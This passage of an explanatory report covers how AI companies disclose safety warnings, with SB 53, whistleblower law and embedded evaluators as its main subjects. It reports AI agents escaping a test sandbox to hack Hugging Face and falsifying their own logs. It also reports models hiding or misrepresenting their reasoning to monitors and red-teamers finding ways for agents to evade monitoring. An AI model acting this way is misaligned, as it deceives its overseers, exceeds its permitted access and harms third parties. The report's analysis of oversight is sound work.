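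In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributed its three incidents to an error in the set-up of an outside firm's test environment, which left the models connected to the internet. The same post describes a separate incident in which a Claude model took unauthorised actions on the live internet during tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute disclosed that incident on 4 August. According to Sabin, Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems in tests.

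### What listed companies tell investors

All these cases come from companies that attracted unusual attention. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) uses a much larger sample and compares AI incidents with what the companies involved had told investors. American securities law requires listed companies to describe their material risks.

The researchers sorted 9,001 incidents from three public databases into 24 types of risk, such as privacy violations or false information. They used AI models to sort the risks that 328 companies had named in their SEC filings into the same types. For 1,901 incidents, they had filings from both before and after the event.

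| Had the company named this type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither before nor after | 950 | 50.0% |

In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already listed that type of risk in its filings. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%. Alphabet did not mention that risk in its filings before or afterwards.

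Whether a company named a risk in its filings depended greatly on who would be harmed. Filings covered 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. When a company had not named a risk before an incident, it did so afterwards in only 9% of cases.

The study does not measure how long warnings stay secret, because it has no internal documents. A company may have failed to disclose a risk because none of its employees had foreseen it. A general sentence about AI making mistakes can also count as disclosure, even if the company was hiding a specific test result. The results also depend on how finely the study divides the risks. If a mention of any AI harm counted as disclosure, the share of incidents with no disclosure would fall from 50% to 26%.

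Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%) in their filings, so an investor who read only the filings would have learned of very few. The companies did not necessarily hide the rest, since they may have announced some in blog posts or press releases, as OpenAI did with Hugging Face. The databases rely on media coverage, so they leave out incidents that no outsider discovered.

Disclosure has improved. The share of incidents with no matching risk in the filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But the sample leaves out privately held companies, including OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

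### Resignations and anonymous fears

Some employees have warned the public directly. Researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary.

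Under OpenAI's old exit agreement, Robinson could have lost his equity for his remark. He might have made it anyway, but he no longer faced this reason for silence, which applied to people who left before 2024.

On 24 November, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates described models that were hard or impossible to contain in tests. Some models hid their reasoning or wrote misleading versions of it for human monitors. Insiders disagreed about whether researchers could solve the problem or the companies should stop training new models.

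OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so harmed its own interests.

The delay for these warnings can't be calculated because nobody has published the date on which an employee first put them in writing. They probably became public within weeks or months, since they concern recent models and working conditions. In September, Anthropic's head of alignment research had already written publicly that development was becoming too fast to keep safe. As at Facebook, the public knew of the broad concern but not of the internal findings behind it.

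### Comparing the cases

The table lists the AI cases by the date on which someone inside the company knew, with the explanation that fits each one best.

| Case | Known inside | Became public | Delay | What ended the silence | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit agreements | 2019 | May 2024 | About 5 years | Press report | Silenced employees |
| Breach of OpenAI's messages | April 2023 | July 2024 | About 15 months | Anonymous sources | Calculation, or honest misjudgement |
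| GPT-4o testers' doubts | By 25 April 2025 | 2 May 2025 | At least 7 days | Company's account of a failed release | Uncertain evidence |
| E-mails about monitoring | Probably by May 2026 | 29 September 2026 | Over 4 months | Leak | Calculation under schedule pressure |
| OpenAI team's observation | About 26 May 2026 | 26 August 2026 | 92 days | Company's report after the attack | Failure to recognise the danger |
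| OpenAI's June alert | 27 June 2026 | 26 August 2026 | 60 days | Company's report after the attack | Failure to recognise the danger |
| Anthropic's test incidents | 23 July 2026 | 30 July 2026 | 7 days | Company's own review | None |
| Fears about unreleased models | No date | 24 November 2026 | Unknown | Anonymous sources | Silenced employees |

In none of these cases was the delay mainly due to a company misinforming its regulator, as Boeing misinformed the FAA, partly because laws on reporting AI incidents are new. The "silenced employees" label for the last row is tentative because the sources did speak, though they withheld their names, which suggests fear.

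Apart from the exit agreements, every known delay is shorter than the 23 months for Facebook's first slides. Part of the difference may be real, since Anthropic's seven-day delay will not grow as more cases emerge unless someone finds that an employee had noticed the incidents before the review. OpenAI's admission also prompted Anthropic to search its records, so one company's disclosure can evidently speed up another's.

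Much of the contrast could arise simply because the AI cases are more recent, though. A warning written on 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, could have stayed secret for at most four years by December 2026, half the median of about eight years in the six older cases. The same truncation made Facebook's delays look short in 2022, and it is more severe for AI developers, whose most important warnings may be only months old.

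The delay also depends on the type of harm. Hugging Face could tell that someone had broken into its servers, and it disclosed the attack three days after it ended. If a chatbot slowly made some users more dependent or anxious, victims would have no such clear evidence, and outsiders might need years of research to notice the harm, which would make the delay more like DuPont's than Challenger's.

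Nearly all the cases in the table come from OpenAI. It may have had more problems, its staff may talk to reporters more readily, or more reporters may be watching it. The table has no cases from Google or Chinese developers, but that isn't evidence that their employees have written fewer warnings.

Even the dates for Hugging Face may change. If Alabama's subpoena or a lawsuit reveals the two employees' full e-mails, or an earlier message that nobody has yet described, the delay will start earlier and be longer than 92 days.

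## Which disclosure channels would work at AI developers

Before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees had e-mailed executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly, and on 27 June 2026 a monitoring tool raised an alert that on-call staff judged harmless. Neither warning stopped the tests. People who want such warnings to have more effect disagree about whether they should go to the company's own leaders, a government office, outside evaluators working inside the company or, as a last resort, the public.

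### The case for each channel

Internal reporting is the fastest channel. A manager who runs a test can stop it within minutes, and nobody has to reveal a trade secret. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in 2024, and Anthropic's safety policy of the same year promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy. California now requires large developers to offer an anonymous channel for reports of serious danger and to give the person who reported monthly updates on the investigation, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for AI company staff written at METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI. The obvious weakness of internal reporting is that the managers who receive a warning may also have a release date to meet.

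Confidential reports would go to government officials, who have no product release date to meet. Supporters expect companies to share more when the press cannot read what they send. An office that hears from every developer could also notice when several have had the same failure. *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Singer, Bateman and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes California's version, in which companies manage the risks and disclose their evidence, and government bodies check it. The approach is meant to spare officials the choice between regulating too early, on poor evidence, and waiting while the danger grows.

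Embedded evaluators are outside assessors with employee-like access. They can read the logs themselves, so they rely less on an employee's courage or an official's technical knowledge, and their careers do not depend on the company. Anthropic compares them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks.

The last channel is legal protection for employees who tell the public. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali et al., 2026) proposes it for cases where other reporting has failed or would be futile, or where the danger is imminent and serious. Signatories of the 2024 "right to warn" letter asked for something similar. Of the four channels, only this one always ends the hazard delay. It could also make the others work better, because managers have more reason to answer an employee's first warning if they know that an ignored employee may lawfully go to a newspaper.

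### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 computing operations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue have extra duties, such as publishing and following a safety framework.

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A large developer that fails to report can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which the state's attorney general enforces, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

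Kodama and Chen list four kinds of incident:

- a loss of control that causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that leads to death or injury
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls

The first three require that somebody has already been harmed. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, and a senior official in the emergency office testified at a hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", according to the news site Mission Local.

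The fourth kind might have applied, because METR later found that the agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs. SB 53 excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it, but OpenAI's test measured hacking ability. The broadcaster KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the exclusion more broadly, as covering the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The official testified more than two weeks before OpenAI published its full account, so the state may have reached its view without knowing about the logs.

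The 15 days start when the company discovers the incident, which leaves less room for delay than the rule that let General Motors wait for its own committee to decide that a safety defect existed. But the company still has to recognise the event as a critical safety incident. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

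The state does not have to publish the incident reports it receives. The emergency office reports to the governor and the legislature, but it must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety, or national security, according to the law's text as posted on Counsel Stack.

### Models that never leave the company

Large developers must also send the emergency office a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule, and the law provides a confidential way to submit them, according to the bill text published by the law firm Sidley.

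The summaries will matter more if companies stop releasing their strongest models. Axios reported in November that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. The public can't test such a model and customers can't report problems with it, so a quarterly summary may be the only regular account outsiders receive. But the duty covers only assessments the company has made, so it would not have forced OpenAI to mention an alert that its staff had dismissed.

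In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. It wants the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) quotes OpenAI's proposed definition of a serious incident: conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. This would cover the attack on Hugging Face. It might not cover agents that take over OpenAI's own servers, as they did on 5 July, because no third party is involved.

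OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the change. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), one technology executive says that smaller competitors might struggle to pay for the new safeguards. This is a reason to examine the proposal's details, but monitoring during training may still be a good idea.

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required yearly audits by outsiders, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. The final law has no such requirement.

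### The lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The claims are unfair competition and public nuisance, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Neither that article nor Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) mentions a claim that OpenAI reported late under SB 53. Such a claim would be hard to win because the state's own official had said that the law did not require a report, and because OpenAI announced its role a day after connecting its agents with the attack, well within the 15-day limit.

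The suit does accuse OpenAI of telling the public too little. According to the complaint, the company acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents during tests in more than 80 incidents, but it had publicly disclosed only 27. If that is right, the public did not know about roughly two-thirds of the incidents until a government with subpoena power began asking questions. The count does not measure severity, and some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial.

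OpenAI told Boone that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI company has found, and that it had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack.

### Who may speak in California

SB 53 also protects employees from retaliation if they work in California and are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or poses a "specific and substantial danger" to the public through a catastrophic risk. Under the law, a catastrophic risk is one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, Fortune (2026) reports. The employee can go to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with authority to investigate. The list does not include journalists or outside evaluators.

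Critics object that California's AI whistleblower protections cover too few people. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes this to late amendments that narrowed eligibility. An engineer who maintains the servers may be the first to notice an AI agent in a system it should not be in, but may not be protected because assessing catastrophic risk is not part of the engineer's job.

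Defenders of SB 53 can point to an older section of California's Labor Code, which protects every employee in the state who reports a suspected violation of any law to a government agency. SB 53 makes a large developer's published safety framework binding, so an engineer who sees the company breaking its framework can report that as a violation. California's Office of Emergency Services must also accept reports of critical incidents from the public.

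This reply is valid but incomplete. It leaves out the employee who sees a danger that is lawful and that the framework does not mention, the case that worried the "right to warn" signatories. It also gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, since a vague promise is hard to break.

### New York, Europe and Congress

| Rule | How soon the company must report | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | In force since January 2026 |
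| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | No deadline, since it protects individuals | Still a bill in July 2026 |

New York's law closely resembles California's, except that it sets a shorter deadline and requires more detailed safety frameworks. Illinois has also followed California's model, according to Singer and colleagues.

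The European Union's AI Act applies to models trained with as little as a tenth of the computing power that SB 53 specifies. Companies can comply by following a code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed. Meta has not signed it, so it must show that it complies by other means. Signatories must tell the European AI Office about a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten and other serious harm within 15.

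The code's follow-up reports may be more useful than its first deadline. A signatory must update the office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident and send a final report within 60 days after that. The reports must analyse the root cause and describe the chain of events. A complete account of the Hugging Face attack would have had to include the signs an OpenAI team noticed in May. But the act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market, and at least one of the models in the attack was unreleased.

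Employees can write to the European AI Office through an online whistleblowing tool. Since August 2026, the EU's Whistleblowing Directive has also protected staff whose contracts fall under EU law. Unlike SB 53, the directive can protect someone who goes public. Normally they must first report to the authorities and see no proper action within three months, but they can go public at once if the danger to the public is imminent. Most staff at OpenAI and Anthropic work in the United States and would not have this protection.

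The federal bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report a substantial and specific danger, or a breach of federal law, to their superiors, a regulator or Congress. A company could not use a confidentiality agreement against them, and an employee who won a retaliation case could get double back pay.

Gitau and colleagues support the bill but find several gaps. An employee reporting a danger must also show that the company failed "to appropriately respond", which lets an employer defend itself by pointing to almost any response. The bill does not cover breaches of state laws such as SB 53, and it does not protect disclosure to the public. It also leaves out the staff of outside evaluation groups, because the AI company does not employ them.

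### Evaluators inside the companies

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff employee-like access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

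Letting a company redact a report or ask for a delay is reasonable in principle, since evaluators may see customers' data or an unrepaired security flaw. But readers cannot tell whether a redaction protects a customer or the company's reputation. METR addressed this in an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI by stating in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers who trust METR therefore know how much the missing passages matter.

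The scope of an agreement can restrict evaluators more than redactions do. When OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate the Hugging Face attack, they could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular behaviour in May. They could describe what 1,200 agents had done, but according to Mission Local, they had agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had handled the incident. On those terms, an evaluator can shorten the hazard delay but not the knowledge delay.

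A second investigation had a more useful scope. Researchers from METR and Redwood spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used in July to monitor its internal agents. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, published on 22 October, METR reported several ways an agent could avoid monitoring. It also found that when the testing began, OpenAI had not been monitoring reinforcement learning runs, in which models are trained by trial and error. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all such runs of its most capable models. Months earlier, the two employees had e-mailed executives about monitoring.

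### Three dismissals

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety employees. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Korbak said OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Balesni said the company accused him in his exit call of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. The third, Jasmine Wang, said OpenAI told her it was firing her for opening an executive's e-mail, using access she had once needed for recruiting and had asked the company to remove.

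OpenAI disputes this. It said all three employees had broken clear rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns," a research leader wrote in a memo to staff. The company has published no details of the violations, and the employees deny leaking anything. METR declined to comment. An outsider cannot tell who is right, and both accounts could be partly true if the employees shared material they thought METR needed and OpenAI thought METR should not have.

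The three wrote in a joint letter that they feared OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR. But the work continued, and METR published its critical findings on the monitoring system three weeks later. OpenAI signed the agreement for embedded assessments in November.

Their other fear, that colleagues would become afraid to speak, is harder to check and matters more for this channel, because even evaluators with good access depend on employees to tell them which of several thousand logs to read. Whatever OpenAI's real reason was, an employee who hears Korbak's story may decide to answer METR's questions but volunteer nothing.

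American law offers little help to an employee who talks to METR. Such a conversation is not a report to the attorney general or a superior, so SB 53's whistleblower protection does not clearly apply, and the federal bill would not obviously fill the gap. An embedded-evaluator agreement could fill it if the company promised not to punish staff for giving evaluators information within the agreed scope, and if someone other than the company settled disputes about that scope.

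### When to hold back

Some warnings can do harm if they come out too early or in too much detail. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and they did not publicly name the algorithms or describe their methods. They said that the public faced no immediate threat and that newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected.

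The case for withholding the methods is strong. A company can often repair a software flaw in weeks, but banks, governments and phone makers may need years to replace a widely used form of encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish their switch to the newer standards in the first half of 2027. If they published the methods after 90 days, the usual limit for software flaws until recently, attackers would have them on 5 March, possibly before the two companies were protected.

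Withholding the existence of the weaknesses would have been much harder to justify, because people don't hurry to replace encryption they believe is secure. Even the partial announcement caused Bitcoin's price to fall sharply and left people with something to protect unable to tell whether the weaknesses affected them. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, so outsiders could at least compare the companies' statement with another source.

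Someone must decide when to release the rest. The companies know the work best, but they have a commercial interest in keeping secret a method that nobody else has. The National Security Agency (NSA) has the expertise and protects American government networks, but it also breaks foreign codes, so it could gain from a weakness that other countries have not repaired. The New York Times reported that the agency had asked both companies to pause this research, but the companies' statement did not announce a pause.

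It would be better for a panel of cryptographers from outside the companies and the NSA to set a date at the start for releasing the details, based on how long the most important users need to switch. The companies or the NSA could ask for more time, but the panel would publish its decision and its reasons. It would also need to release the details early if others found the weaknesses, which could happen soon, since two companies have already found such weaknesses independently. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who supports careful disclosure, argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

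This argument for secrecy does not apply to most of the warnings at OpenAI. A statement in June that agents had got onto the internet during a test would have helped attackers very little, as long as it left out the flaw the agents had used.

### The two warnings, channel by channel

The table shows whom each warning could have reached before the break-in began on 11 July, assuming the employees sent their e-mails by about 11 May.

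| Channel | Alert of 27 June | E-mails to executives |
|---|---|---|
| Internal reporting | On-call staff the same day, and leaders by 28 June if a rule had sent such alerts upwards within 24 hours | Executives in May, who went ahead with the tests |
| Report to government | Nobody, because SB 53 did not require a report | The attorney general in May, if the employees had written to that office |
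| Embedded evaluators | Evaluators in late June, if they could see live alerts | Evaluators in May, if an employee had told them |
| Disclosure to the public | Nobody, because staff saw no danger | Newspaper readers in June, if the employees had waited a month and then gone public |

A faster deadline by itself would have made little difference to the June alert. If SB 53 had applied, its 15-day deadline, counted from 27 June, would have fallen on 12 July, the second day of the attack. New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 30 June, but a company that considers an event harmless does not report it under either law. Whistleblower protection would not have helped either, since the on-call staff had nothing they wanted to reveal.

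An internal rule that automatically sent any sign of an agent on the open internet to the head of security would have had the best chance of working. It would have given that person 13 days to connect the sign with what another team had seen in May. Embedded evaluators might also have made the connection, since they would not have shared the staff's expectation that a hacking test produces signs of hacking. But they would have needed access to alerts as they arrived. The August investigators reviewed a period that included 27 June, but by then they could only document what had happened.

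An anonymous hotline would only have delivered the e-mails' message to the same executives. But SB 53 entitles an employee who uses the anonymous channel to a monthly update, so the executives would have had to report on their investigation by about 11 June. The requirement would have put modest pressure on them and created a dated record that they had considered the matter.

The employees could have written to the attorney general. The law would have protected them if they reasonably believed that weak monitoring violated OpenAI's published framework. The attorney general's office could have asked questions in May or June, or it might have set the letter aside, as the SEC did with the warnings about Madoff. The public would have heard nothing in either case.

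Evaluators would have been more likely to understand the e-mails and to test the claim. METR published its report on monitoring 93 days after the date of the system it describes. At the same pace, an inquiry that began on 11 May would have produced a public report around 12 August, a month too late to prevent the attack but seven weeks before the newspaper article. The evaluators would have told the company their findings before publishing them, perhaps in early June.

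Going public would have been the surest way to make executives respond before July, but also the riskiest for the employees, because SB 53 does not protect someone who talks to a newspaper. Even the European directive might not have protected them until August unless they could show that the danger was imminent, which nobody could have proved in May.

### Where the advocates disagree

Most advocates want several channels at once. They differ on how each should work, and better evidence could settle much of the argument.

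- **What should trigger a report to the government.** OpenAI wants the law to cover dangerous conduct during tests. California's emergency office told Mission Local that lawmakers never meant SB 53 to cover every security incident at an AI developer. Researchers could apply OpenAI's proposed wording to the 80 or more incidents it described to investigators, and count how many reports would result and how many of the serious incidents had smaller ones before them.
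- **Whether those reports should stay confidential.** If a state began to publish them and companies then reported less, the supporters of confidentiality would be right. Testing this requires an independent count of incidents, which embedded evaluators could supply, because a fall in reports could also mean that fewer things had gone wrong.
- **How much control a company can keep over its evaluators.** A public list of every redaction and delay that a company requested, with the evaluators' view of whether it affected their conclusions, would show whether companies use these powers to protect secrets or reputations.
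- **Who needs legal protection.** For each known incident, someone could record the job of the person who noticed it first. If most were engineers or contractors with no responsibility for risk, SB 53's list of protected employees is too short.
- **Whether protecting disclosure to the public would spread dangerous knowledge.** Haugen's documents embarrassed Facebook, and the article on the e-mails embarrassed OpenAI, but neither gave readers a method of attack. Two cases are too few to settle the matter. Security experts could review a larger set of leaks from AI companies and judge how many helped anyone do harm, and whether the employee could have made the same point without the harmful details.
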